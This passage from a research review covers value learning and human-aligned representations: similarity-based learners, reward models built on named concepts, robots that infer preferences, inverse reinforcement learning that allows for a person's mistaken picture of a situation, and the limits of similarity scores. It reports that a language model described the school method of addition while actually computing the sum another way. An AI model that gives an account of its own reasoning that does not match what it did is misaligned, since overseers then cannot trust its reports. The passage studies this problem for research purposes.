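The team gave each matrix to the same kernel regression learner. For 1,000 steps, the learner chose among 25 of the acts and received people's ratings, with noise added, as rewards. It then chose among the other 25 acts without further feedback. The team ran this 100 times per model with different splits of the acts, and repeated the experiment with nine other qualities that people had rated.

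The table shows how strongly the learner's mean score correlated with the human alignment of its matrix. The last two columns use the same held-out scores, but one measures alignment only on pairs of a new and a known act, and the other only on pairs of known acts.

| Value | While learning | Held-out acts | Held-out, new–known pairs | Held-out, known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.360 | 0.631 | 0.770 | 0.497 |
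| Integrity | 0.230 | 0.610 | 0.771 | 0.526 |
| Loyalty | 0.350 | 0.598 | 0.747 | 0.446 |
| Social status | 0.131 | 0.550 | 0.732 | 0.418 |
| Compassion | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.691 | 0.537 |
| Popularity | 0.235 | 0.453 | 0.623 | 0.403 |
| Honesty | 0.075 | 0.405 | 0.601 | 0.347 |
| Fairness | 0.150 | 0.353 | 0.573 | 0.345 |
| Enjoyability | 0.311 | 0.225 | 0.496 | 0.274 |
| Difficulty | 0.130 | −0.241 | −0.063 | −0.475 |

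For nine of the ten values, learners with more human-like matrices made better choices among acts they had never tried. For the same nine, alignment on pairs of one new and one known act predicted success better than alignment on pairs of known acts, as expected from the formula.

The correlations in the learning phase are much weaker. With 1,000 steps and 25 acts, a learner can try each act 40 times on average, so it hardly needs to use the similarity between acts. The experiment therefore tests whether judgments extend to new acts, but provides little evidence about whether a handful of judgments would be enough. The evidence for faster learning comes mostly from the simulations.

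Alignment did not always make the learning phase safer either. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, learners with more human-like similarity matrices chose slightly more acts rated below 50 (the correlation for morality was 0.139). Wynn and colleagues found that the extra acts scored just under 50 and these learners chose far fewer very bad acts. On held-out acts, better alignment went with fewer bad choices for every value except difficulty.

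Difficulty does not fit the pattern. Wynn and colleagues report no significant effect on held-out acts, but the correlation of −0.241 is further from zero than the 0.131 for social status, which they count as significant. More human-like matrices therefore seem to have made choices about difficulty somewhat worse. The team suspects that ratings of difficulty depend too much on each person's own abilities. Another possible reason is that people rarely think about effort when they compare two acts.

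A control experiment asked whether the human matrix would help with any reward at all. The team made the reward depend only on the number of characters in an act's description, and built a second matrix from differences in length. These are the mean scores, out of 100:

| Matrix | Reward | While learning | Held-out acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Morality | 80.0 | 71.3 |
| Length | Morality | 44.1 | 51.6 |
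| Human | Length | 70.2 | 48.3 |
| Length | Length | 80.4 | 44.3 |

During learning, each matrix did best on its own task, so the human matrix isn't better at everything. The control is less convincing on held-out acts, where the human matrix did slightly better even on text length. The team says the length matrix is sensitive to how the acts are split, and that in further runs it usually did at least about as well as the human one.

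### Would making a model more human-aligned help?

These correlations come from existing models, and those with more human-like matrices may also be larger or better trained, which could explain their success. To address part of this problem, Wynn and colleagues blended each model's matrix with the human one, gradually increasing the human share. If a model gives a pair 0.2 and people give it 0.8, an even blend gives it 0.5. Performance improved for every model, which suggests that a more human-like matrix itself improves performance.

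But the team didn't retrain a model. The blended matrices also contained people's similarity judgments about the acts the team held out for testing. A retrained model would have to produce human-like similarities for acts that nobody had compared, and the main question is whether it can.

The models also covered a narrow range of alignment with people, from 0.063 to 0.396 (GPT-4), so none came close to the human matrix. The team reports *p*-values below 0.0001 even for correlations as small as 0.131. Twenty matrices can't produce a *p*-value that low from a correlation that small, so the team must have counted individual runs. Repeating the runs measures each matrix more precisely, but it doesn't add any models.

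The benefit almost disappeared when nine language models did the task themselves. They read a list of earlier acts and rewards and chose the next act by number. The correlation between alignment and mean reward was only 0.1, and most models averaged fewer than one immoral choice per run. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to the models having little room to improve, since developers had already trained them extensively on human preferences. If so, human-like similarities would matter more for values that such training doesn't cover, such as what a particular user wants.

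The "few judgments" don't include the comparisons needed to fill in the human matrix. For that, 200 people made 140 comparisons each, or 28,000 in total, while rating all 50 acts for morality directly took 1,000 judgments. A human matrix only saves effort if it can be used for many values or many people, or if a model can learn the pattern from some acts and apply it to others, as AligNet's teacher model did with pictures.

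Finally, all the raters were English-speaking internet users from the US, and the team averaged their ratings. If ten people give an act 90 and ten give it 10, the average is 50, the same as for an act that everyone considers neutral. A learner trained on averages can't distinguish a controversial act from a neutral one. Similarities can lose the same information. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), a study of how people and language models compare terms, found that even small models often matched the majority's choice, but that distances in their representations didn't capture human disagreement well.

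### How lessons spread inside language models

What a language model learns about one case seems to spread to similar cases, much as in kernel regression, although language models don't learn by that method. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained models on one value and measured how their tendency to act on many other values changed. The researchers also recorded the models' internal activity while the models applied each value. The similarity between two values in that activity helped predict how far training on one would affect the other.

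This supports the general mechanism, but not the claim that human-like similarities are better. A model extends a lesson to whatever it represents as similar, whether or not people see the same similarities, and for moral concepts they may not. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) reports a comparison of virtue and vice in 23 models, across five areas of morality that some psychologists call moral foundations. For each area, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between a typical vector for the virtue and one for the vice, which is −1 for opposite directions and 1 for the same direction.

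| Virtue and vice | Average similarity | Models with a positive similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctity and degradation | −0.75 | 0 of 23 |
| Loyalty and betrayal | −0.56 | 2 of 23 |
| Fairness and cheating | −0.29 | 4 of 23 |
| Care and harm | 0.31 | 18 of 23 |
| Authority and subversion | 0.65 | 21 of 23 |

Most of the models therefore placed care near harm. A learner that used those similarities in the formula above would rate a caring act lower after being told that two harmful acts are bad.

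These models may still be able to tell care from harm, just as a model that places lizards near plants can still recognise lizards. But a learner would need examples of both care and harm to find out how they differ. Training on human similarity judgments might make those examples unnecessary if people judge care and harm to be less alike than the models do. People would have to judge how acts compare morally, because those who only notice the subject matter may also group a nurse with an attacker.

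### Reward models and robots that use nameable features

Human-like similarities reduce what a learner has to find out from judgments. Describing each situation by a few features that people recognise does the same. If φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are three such features, a learner can assume that the reward is

$$R = \theta_1\phi_1 + \theta_2\phi_2 + \theta_3\phi_3$$

and then only has to learn three weights.

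*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to reward models, which developers use to train chat models. A reward model predicts which of two AI answers people would prefer. The paper's model scores an answer on ten named concepts, such as helpfulness and honesty, and combines the scores with weights that depend on the question. Labelling every answer for every concept is expensive, so the method selects the labels that should reduce the model's uncertainty most. The model learned the concepts faster with these labels than with randomly chosen ones, but it was no better at predicting preferences.

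If the predictions depended on the concepts matching their names, better concepts should improve them. Laguna and colleagues blame the lack of improvement on noisy or biased preference data. Leakage could also be responsible, since they trained the concepts and the preferences jointly. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, and the preference dataset doesn't rely on human labels either, so we can't tell from the results how many human judgments such a model would need.

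In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) studied a robot arm that carries things past a laptop, a stove or a person. The importance of a feature depends on the situation. For example, distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot. Their method first shows people two situations and asks in which one the robot better respects a single named feature. From the answers, it learns a version of the feature adjusted for the situation. When the stove is cold, the adjusted feature should have the same value at any distance. The robot then uses ordinary preferences to learn how much weight to give each feature.

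With simulated users, the method needed a tenth as many preference judgments as earlier methods to reach the same accuracy, and it was up to 15% more accurate with only 5 to 10 judgments. Those figures leave out the questions about features that users answered first, 100 for one feature or 300 for three. The comparison is still fair, because the earlier methods received as many judgments in their own first stage. But a robot that has to learn only one preference would still need over a hundred answers, so the method is worthwhile when the same features serve many preferences.

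Words can replace some of these answers. A robot that sees someone carry a mug around a laptop can't tell whether the person was avoiding the laptop, staying near the table or just moving in a curve. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, gave the instruction "Stay away from the laptop" to a language model, which marked the parts of the robot's 19-number description of the scene that matter. During training, they added a penalty for every part *j* that the language model had marked as irrelevant:

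$$\sum_j (1 - m_j)\,\big|\, r(s^{(j)}) - r(s) \,\big|$$

Here *m*ⱼ is 1 for a relevant part and 0 for an irrelevant one, *r*(*s*) is the estimated reward for scene *s*, and *s*⁽ʲ⁾ is the same scene with part *j* randomly changed. If moving the table changes the reward by 0.3, the penalty grows by 0.3, so the robot learns to ignore the table. The method did up to 15% better than earlier ones that learn from language, with up to 4.7 times less data.

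Another way to save effort is to ask people about the features they taught poorly. People can't attend to everything at once, so their demonstrations show some features better than others. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, aimed preference questions at the poorly taught features and told people which features each question was about. In simulation, targeting the questions beat a standard way of choosing them by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a user study, the targeting and the explanations each helped, and combining them helped more.

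*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) also lets people edit the features. When someone tells the robot not to spill coffee on a laptop, a language model adds distance from the laptop as a feature, widens it to all electronics, and removes features that no longer matter. The robot still learns the weights from demonstrations. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, it learned the intended reward after one or two corrections. Its performance held up as corrections accumulated, while methods that could only add or only remove features got worse.

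The speed depends on the language model correctly guessing what a person means. According to the same paper, such guessing works for widely held preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. Its study with 12 people couldn't show how serious this problem is, because the researchers told participants which preference to teach.

People's preferences often differed when Forsey-Smerek and colleagues let 12 people teach a robot their own. Six wanted a utensil's sharpness to affect the robot's distance from a person in roughly the same way, and the other six wanted five different variations. A robot that started from the most common view would need few judgments from the first six. The others would have to correct it, and if it was too sure of that view, it could need more judgments from them than a robot that started with no view.

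## Inferring values when the person and the machine see the situation differently

A machine can also learn what people want by watching what they do, without asking them to rate anything. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine looks for the goals that would make someone's actions sensible and represents those goals as a reward function, which assigns a score to each outcome. If a person always leaves their spinach uneaten at home, the machine infers that they dislike it and predicts that they won't order it in a restaurant.

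The standard method assumes that people know what their actions lead to and choose well, apart from some random error. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, object that people plan with a construal, a picture of the situation that leaves out some details. Someone standing in a bike lane may not have noticed the lane. A learner that ignores this possibility could conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle. The team argues that machines therefore have to align their concepts with people's before they can align their values.

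### Why Alice goes to the fast-food place

In the paper's main example, Alice wants coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant.

A standard learner works out the probability of each possible reward function *R* given her route ζ:

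$$P(R \mid \zeta) \propto P(R)\,P(\zeta \mid R)$$

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the learner rescales the results until they add up to 1. To calculate *P*(ζ | *R*), it assumes that Alice plans with the true map of the city, *T*. Rane and colleagues' learner treats the map in her head, *T̃*, as a second unknown and infers both together:

$$P(R, \tilde T \mid \zeta) \propto P(R, \tilde T)\,P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde T)$$

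Suppose both learners watch Alice in three neighbourhoods. In one, the bakery is on an open street and she goes there. In the other two, it is in a courtyard and she chooses fast food. Assume that, with probability 0.95, people go to the best place they think they can reach, and that all four combinations in the table are equally likely before these observations (the numbers are invented).

| Alice prefers | Knows about the unlocked buildings | Probability of her three trips | Joint posterior |
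|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 | 0.25% |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857 | 90.25% |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 | 4.75% |
| Fast food | No | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 | 4.75% |

The standard learner uses only the rows marked "yes", so it assigns a 95% probability to Alice preferring fast food. The joint learner assigns a 90.5% probability to her preferring the bakery.

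The joint learner needs the trip to the open bakery to reach this answer. It would give the bakery a probability of only about a third from the two courtyard trips alone. It also needs a reasonable starting estimate of what people overlook. If its starting estimate of the chance that Alice didn't know about the buildings had been less than 5%, it would have reached the same conclusion as the standard learner.

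### The simulation and the human observers

Rane and colleagues tested both learners in three grid worlds, where three-by-three blocks of squares stand for buildings. Lighter squares called notches let a walker pass through a block. Each simulated walker either used the notches or treated every block as solid, and preferred either a pink goal or a yellow one. These four scenarios produced twelve routes across the three grids.

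The two learners did about equally well when the walker understood notches. When the walker preferred the pink goal but didn't understand notches, it reached that goal in only one of the three grids, and the reward-only learner wrongly inferred with high confidence that it preferred yellow. The joint learner inferred the preference correctly.

The test was easy for the joint learner because it had only two construals to choose from, and the walkers used exactly those two. The team acknowledges that a hard-coded list like this would not be enough in real settings.

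The team then showed 100 people replays of the same routes and asked whether each walker had realised that the notches were passable, and whether the walker preferred pink to yellow. Participants judged the preference correctly 98% to 99% of the time in three of the scenarios. In the hard one, 70% judged it correctly, so most allowed for what the walker might have missed, but the other 30% gave the same wrong answer as the reward-only learner.

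The instructions warned participants that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches and that a goal could therefore seem out of reach. So the experiment shows that people can use this information, but not that they would think of it unprompted. The joint learner's answers about rewards correlated with people's at 0.970, compared with 0.757 for the reward-only learner. But each correlation is based on four scenarios, and the difference comes almost entirely from the hard one.

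### Testing the bound on the damage

Rane and colleagues also give a formula for how much worse a machine might do if it ignores construals. Let *V* be the total reward that a learner's policy earns in the real world, with a reward *n* steps ahead multiplied by γⁿ. Then

$$\left|V_{\text{joint}} - V_{\text{reward only}}\right| \le \frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\big\lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde T(\cdot \mid s,a)\big\rVert_1$$

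*R*max is the size of the largest reward. The last factor is the largest difference between the two maps over all positions *s* and actions *a*. If Alice tries to walk into an unlocked building, she actually gets inside with probability 1 and stays where she is with probability 0. On her own map these probabilities are 0 and 1, so the two differences add up to 2.

If Alice wrongly thinks a single door is locked, the largest difference between the maps is 2, however accurate the rest of her map is. With γ = 0.9 and *R*max = 1, the bound is then 0.9/0.01 × 2 = 180. But no policy can earn more than 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 or less than −10, so two policies can never differ by more than 20. At this value of γ, the bound is informative only if the largest difference between the maps is below about 0.22.

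*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020), the source of the bound, calls it tight and supports this with an example in which the gap is γ/(1 − γ) times the difference between the maps. With the same numbers, that gap is 18, which is a tenth of the bound but close to the true maximum of 20. A mismatch can therefore do great harm in an unfavourable case. The harm to Alice may or may not be great, because it depends on how much she prefers the bakery, which the bound doesn't show.

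Viano and colleagues also assume that the demonstrator acts in a different environment from the learner's, while Alice acts in the real city and only plans with a simplified version of it. This difference doesn't matter here, because someone who believes a door is locked takes the same route as someone facing a locked door. It would matter if Alice believed a locked door was open, since she would walk up to it and turn back.

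### Modelling Alice's map without adopting it

The joint learner uses Alice's map to explain her route, but keeps its own map, on which the building is unlocked. If it replaced its own map with hers, it would still infer her preference correctly, with 95% confidence in the example above, because only the two "no" rows would remain. But it could not tell her how to get to the bakery, since its map would show no way in. It also could not explain how a neighbour walked straight through the building.

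So the result supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. To infer Alice's values, a machine has to represent how she sees the situation, but its own representation of the situation can differ from hers. Methods such as AligNet instead move the model's own representations closer to people's.

The equations also cover only one kind of conceptual difference. Alice and the learner disagree about which doors open, but the reward function applies to the same places on both maps, and "bakery" means the same thing to both of them. The method therefore doesn't help when a value depends on something missing from the machine's model, such as the happiness of ghosts.

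Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, apply the same idea to people's ratings. One of their examples is a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought it was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, and rewarded it. Lang and Forré assume that a person's rating of a video *o*, and the real value of the behaviour ξ, are

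$$\text{rating}(o) = \sum_i b_i(o)\,r_i, \qquad \text{value}(\xi) = \sum_i x_i(\xi)\,r_i$$

Here *r*ᵢ is how much the person likes feature *i*, *b*ᵢ is how much of it they believe is present, and *x*ᵢ is how much is actually present. Given the person's beliefs, a learner can infer each *r*ᵢ from their ratings and then apply it to what actually happened.

Different likings can sometimes fit the same ratings. Suppose the person rates a video 1 when they believe that the hand is near the ball and holding it, and 0 when they believe neither. Then the likings for "near" and "holding" must add up to 1, but these ratings don't determine how to divide that total. If the person also gives a 0 to a video where the hand is near the ball but clearly open, the liking for "near" must be 0 and the liking for "holding" must be 1. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when people's beliefs about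 the videos vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Alice's trip to the open bakery resolved the same kind of ambiguity.

To use this method, the learner must predict what the evaluator believes, as the human simulator did in the vault example. Predicting those beliefs is useful here, as long as the learner keeps them separate from its own account of what happened.

### The argument for sharing concepts

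Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue more broadly for building machines that understand the world through the same concepts as people. They compare a machine and a person to an adult and a young child watching someone pour equal amounts of juice into a short glass and a tall one. The child has no concept of volume and thinks the tall glass holds more, so the two may not agree on a fair share.

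This example supports modelling the child's concepts at least as well as it supports sharing them. An adult can predict that the child will want the tall glass without giving up the concept of volume, and would be wrong to give it up. Prediction alone doesn't end the quarrel, but the child still wouldn't get a fair share if the adult came to believe that the tall glass held more.

The case for human-like concepts is stronger where the machine lacks a concept that people have. A machine can't consider whether Alice has overlooked an unlocked building if it has no way to represent one. The paper says a self-driving car killed a pedestrian because it had no concept of people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. A person and a machine may also use the same word for different concepts. In a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, a speaker of an unknown language points toward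 a rabbit and says "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and both fit everything the listener sees. Similarly, a machine that uses the word "bakery" correctly in ordinary conversation might mean something slightly different by it than people do.

These arguments show that a machine needs access to human concepts, but not that it should have only those. In the 2024 paper, Rane and colleagues treat the understanding that people share as a lower bound, and they accept that unusual solutions can be desirable, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have made.

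Lang and Forré offer a more precise standard for access. A machine meets it if a linear formula can translate its features into a person's and reproduce that person's beliefs about what they observe, even if the features aren't exact copies. Such a translation can exist even when the machine's similarity matrix looks nothing like a person's, as with the two signals in Muttenthaler and colleagues' survey. The machine's representation therefore doesn't have to be organised around human concepts, as long as they can be recovered from it. Lang and Forré suggest building these models from large pretrained networks, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tried it.

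### What it costs to infer a construal

Inferring how each person construes each situation can take far more work than assuming that everyone sees what the machine sees. If a scene contains *n* details that a person may or may not notice, there are 2ⁿ possible construals. Construals also change over time. *Alignment Games* (2026) describes how people assemble their understanding of a concept from the task, their goals and what they remember, and how acting on that understanding can lead them to revise it.

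Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, reduce the work by looking for a person's lasting habits of attention, λ, such as a tendency to ignore ice on the road. They add up the probability of the person's behaviour over all the construals *C* that those habits might produce:

$$P(\zeta \mid \lambda) = \sum_C P(\zeta \mid C)\,P(C \mid \lambda)$$

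They tested this on ten real traffic scenes with 215 simulated drivers, each of whom noticed only one other vehicle at a time. The method reliably recovered the drivers' habits from 12 minutes of driving each. Evaluating the 166 possible construals took an hour on one graphics processor, and inferring each driver's habits then took about three and a half minutes on a laptop. The results of the longer first step can be reused for other drivers in the same scene.

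The computing time would rise steeply if drivers could notice any combination of vehicles. With 17 vehicles, roughly the average here, there are 131,072 combinations, and evaluating them at the same speed would take about 33 days per scene. The team also assumed it knew what the drivers wanted. A learner that also had to infer goals, as with Alice, would have to repeat the evaluation for different goals.

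In a simpler driving game, Banerjee and colleagues found that habits of ignoring parked cars were harder to infer than habits of ignoring traffic cones. Hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty that the simulated drivers tended to notice parked cars whatever their habits, so their behaviour gave little evidence of those habits. In the same game, a standard learner fitted the behaviour of a driver who ignored ice by adding a reward for driving on it. Even the best fit produced behaviour that was noisier than the driver's and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A machine could treat a poor fit like this as a sign that the person sees the situation differently.

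A network can also learn to make the inference directly. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, trained one on simulated pedestrians who sometimes wrongly believed a place was closed, a situation close to Alice's. The network has separate outputs for what a pedestrian wants and which of 24 places they think are open, and it predicts their destination from these outputs and their current route. If someone stops visiting a favourite place, that is evidence they think it has closed.

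The network was poor at finding the false beliefs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged closures that were right with the share of believed closures that it found, was 33%. Across all beliefs it was right 76.1% of the time, but always answering "open" would have scored at least 79%, since no walker thought more than five places were closed. A version without the belief output came within one percentage point of it at predicting destinations. Training a network to predict where people go therefore does little to make it separate what they believe from what they want. The distinction matters when people's beliefs change, for instance when someone tells Alice about the unlocked building. Doering and colleagues could train the belief output only because their simulator supplied the walkers' actual beliefs, which real data on people's movements don't contain.

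Another option is to infer values without modelling the person. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on examples of behaviour paired with the goals behind it. In simulated robot tasks, the network inferred goals from very poor demonstrations as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. It could learn that a trip to a fast-food place reveals little about someone's preferences when the bakery is in a courtyard, but only from examples of people like Alice whose preferences are already known.

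Language models may make explicit inference practical in more situations. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses one, instead of a hand-built simulator, to estimate how likely an action is given a person's goal and beliefs. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) extended inverse planning to stories about everyday life, where a relationship limits what people do much as a wall does. In six experiments with 1,554 people, its model captured what participants inferred about the characters' desires, surroundings and relationships. The model therefore describes how observers interpret behaviour, and the observers may be wrong, as 30% were about the walker who didn't understand notches.

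All the methods that infer a construal still need a good guess about what people tend to miss. Human-aligned training based on odd-one-out judgments doesn't provide that guess, because those judgments concern objects in plain view, whereas Alice hadn't noticed that a door was open.

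## How matched similarity can hide different internal computation

A model could group objects just as people do but form and use those groups in ways no person would. AligNet trains a model on similarities alone, so the changes it can guarantee depend on how much we can infer about a network from its similarity matrix.

### What the matrix leaves open

Write the activity of one layer as a table *X*, with a row for each picture and a column for each unit, so that the similarity matrix is *XX*ᵀ. The example of the dog, the cake and the roast chicken holds for any rotation. Rotating the rows multiplies *X* by a matrix *R* for which *RR*ᵀ is the identity matrix, so

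$$(XR)(XR)^\top = XRR^\top X^\top = XX^\top$$

The next layer can undo the rotation by multiplying by *R*ᵀ, so the network's answers don't have to change either.

The rotated network arguably does the same computation in different coordinates, but the matrix can also miss differences that no change of coordinates removes. Suppose a network represents each object by two numbers, a large one for its kind and a small one for whether it is genuine.

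| Object | Kind | Genuine or not |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 1 | 0.1 |
| Glass copy of a diamond | 1 | −0.1 |
| Apple | −1 | 0.1 |
| Wax apple | −1 | −0.1 |

The similarity between the diamond and its copy is 1 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.99. In a network that leaves out the second number, it is 1. Across all six pairs, the ordinary correlation between the two networks' similarities is above 0.9999. Yet a later layer in the first network can multiply the second number by 10 to restore it to full strength, and base its answer entirely on whether the diamond is genuine. The network without that number can't tell the diamond from its copy. A labelled concept unit can leak information in much the same way, through small differences in its value.

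The rank correlation is lower here, at 0.87, because the simpler network gives several pairs exactly the same similarity and the small number breaks those ties. With many objects and few exact ties, the rank correlation would also be close to 1, because the small number can only reorder pairs whose similarities are within 0.02 of each other.

The matrix also covers only the objects that researchers tested. A unit that responds only to x-rays outputs 0 for every photograph of a household object, so adding or removing it doesn't change the matrix. Similarly, a network might recognise boats by the water around them. It would group boats as people do in most photographs, and the difference would appear only in a picture of a boat out of the water, such as one on a trailer.

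### Features that a network uses but barely represents

Ordinary training produces faint signals of this kind. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about the same input. The first answer depended on the input in a simple, linear way, and the second in a complicated way. The network answered both questions perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the first answer accounted for over 50% of the variation in activity and the second for only about 5%.

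This distorts comparisons between networks. The network that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on the same hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks.

Part of the reason is that networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned first account for more of a network's activity. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Another reason is that networks can represent a complicated feature in several quite different ways. Suppose the question is whether exactly one of two switches is on. One network might have a unit for "only the left switch is on" and a unit for "only the right switch is on", so it represents "both off" and "both on" identically,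 as (0, 0). Another might have units for "at least one is on" and "both are on", which separ​ate those two cases, as (0, 0) and (1, 1), but represent "only left" and "only right" identically, as (1, 0). Both networks can answer the question perfectly, even though they give matching representations to different pairs of cases.

So two networks can have a high similarity score even though they compute different things, or a low score even though they compute the same things. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks, and also find that features that are rare in the training data account for less of a network's activity. This matters for values because a morally decisive fact, such as whether someone consented, could be both rare in the data and hard to compute. A model might then closely match people's similarity judgments but differ from them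 on that fact.

The team discusses homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. This technique lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Someone comparing the encrypted values would see little sign of what they represent, even though the calculation gives the right result.

### Regrouping a network's units without changing its scores

A faint feature might be only a minor part of a network. To test whether the scores can also miss a large change, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, deliberately changed how a network was organised. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and studied a layer of 800 units. Half of the networks were trained in the ordinary way. For the other half, the researchers added an extra loss to the usual one, with a weight λ of 10. This loss compares units by their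 responses to a batch of images, making the responses more similar for units that respond most to the same digit and less similar for units that respond most to different digits.

The extra loss therefore acts on the columns of *X*, while the similarity matrix compares its rows. A rotation can change how the columns relate to one another without affecting how the rows do, so training can in principle alter one and preserve the other. With 20 random starts for each kind of network, the averages were:

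| Measure | Ordinary networks | Regrouped networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Organisation of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Spread of contributions | 5.919 | 5.756 |
| Overlap between digits | 0.463 | 0.407 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred images | 31.8% | 28.2% |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is the usual rank correlation, computed here from distances between images. Neither RSA nor CKA differed significantly between the two kinds of network, but the other four measures did.

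To measure organisation, Bertram and colleagues represented each network's units as a cloud of points, with units that respond alike close together. They then measured how well the distances within one cloud could be matched to those within another. Two clouds of the same shape score 1, and a cloud collapsed to a single point scores 0. The units of the ordinary networks formed a smooth cloud, while those of the regrouped networks formed separate clumps for different digits.

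The next two measures are based on each unit's contribution to each answer, which the team calculated by multiplying the unit's activity by how strongly the score for a digit depends on that unit. The spread is the entropy of these contributions, which is higher when they are divided among more units. If the paper uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the ordinary networks' spread corresponds to an even split among about 372 units, and the regrouped networks' to about 316. The overlap is the average cosine similarity between the contributions for one digit and those for another. A lower overlap means the network uses units that are more specialised for each digit.

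The result on blurred images is the weakest. It is statistically significant only when averaged over the three heaviest levels of blur, and the difference at any single level could be due to chance. The regrouped networks were also slightly less accurate on clear images (98.3% compared with 98.6%).

The similarity scores did reflect some of the change. When the team raised λ to 50, RSA fell to 0.897 and CKA to 0.936. Even at λ = 10, a network compared with its own ordinary version scored 0.968 on RSA instead of 1. But a different random start seems to lower the score about as much, so nobody would suspect from the score that the units had been rearranged.

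The experiment shows that such a separation is possible in a small network on a simple task. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that their extra loss also made units respond more selectively, so they can't attribute the other differences to the regrouping alone. They also don't claim that the shape of the cloud identifies the circuits that produce the answers.

In recordings from the retinas and brains of mice, well-chosen groups of about 5% of the recorded neurons could largely reproduce the similarity scores of the full population. A high similarity score may therefore describe only a small part of a system.

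### The same output from different parts

Networks with matching similarities can have different internal organisation, and so can networks with matching outputs. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. Every hidden unit also has a value at each pixel, so the team could display each unit as a picture and see how the network builds the drawing.

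One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and software bred new networks from their choices. The visitors weren't trying to produce a skull. The team made the other network by giving the same arrangement of units random weights and training it to reproduce the finished skull pixel by pixel. The two networks' drawings look identical.

In the Picbreeder network, the skull's left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different units correspond to its overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained copy, the units' outputs look like disordered patches, and symmetry appears only in the final image. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can widen the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing one in the copy distorts the whole picture.

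The copy could in principle look disordered only because it has the same parts in rotated coordinates. Kumar and colleagues tested this by looking for clearer directions in the copy's activity and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The copy's drawings still broke up, while the Picbreeder network's drawings still varied in sensible ways. The main weakness of the evidence is that the detailed comparisons cover only three drawings. The team also matched the networks' outputs and not their similarity scores, so those scores might have revealed the difference between the hidden layers.

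The team offers the pair as an imperfect analogy for a human brain and a language model trained to imitate what people write. The analogy also fits AligNet, because a model can learn to reproduce people's odd-one-out choices without acquiring the parts of the mind that produce them.

Language models show more clearly how an unfamiliar procedure can produce a familiar answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two routes at the same time. One estimates that the sum is around 92. The other works out that the last digit is 5, because numbers ending in 6 and 9 always add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

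When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. It could have learned this explanation from text that people wrote, and learned separately how to add. A pupil would give the same answer and explanation, so neither would lead anyone to suspect that the model uses parallel routes.

Still, the researchers could describe both routes in plain words. Features such as "ends in 6" and "close to 36" are easy to name, even though the model combines them differently than a pupil would. This supports the critics' claim that human-like concepts can be part of an alien computation, but it also shows that people can understand such a computation once someone has traced it.

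### A flexible fit can pick the wrong model

Researchers often fit an adapter to a model before comparing it with people, as AligNet's team did with its teacher. Many models predict human choices well after this fitting, so it becomes harder to tell which ones resembled people beforehand. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how serious this problem is by running the comparison on artificial data, where they knew the right answer.

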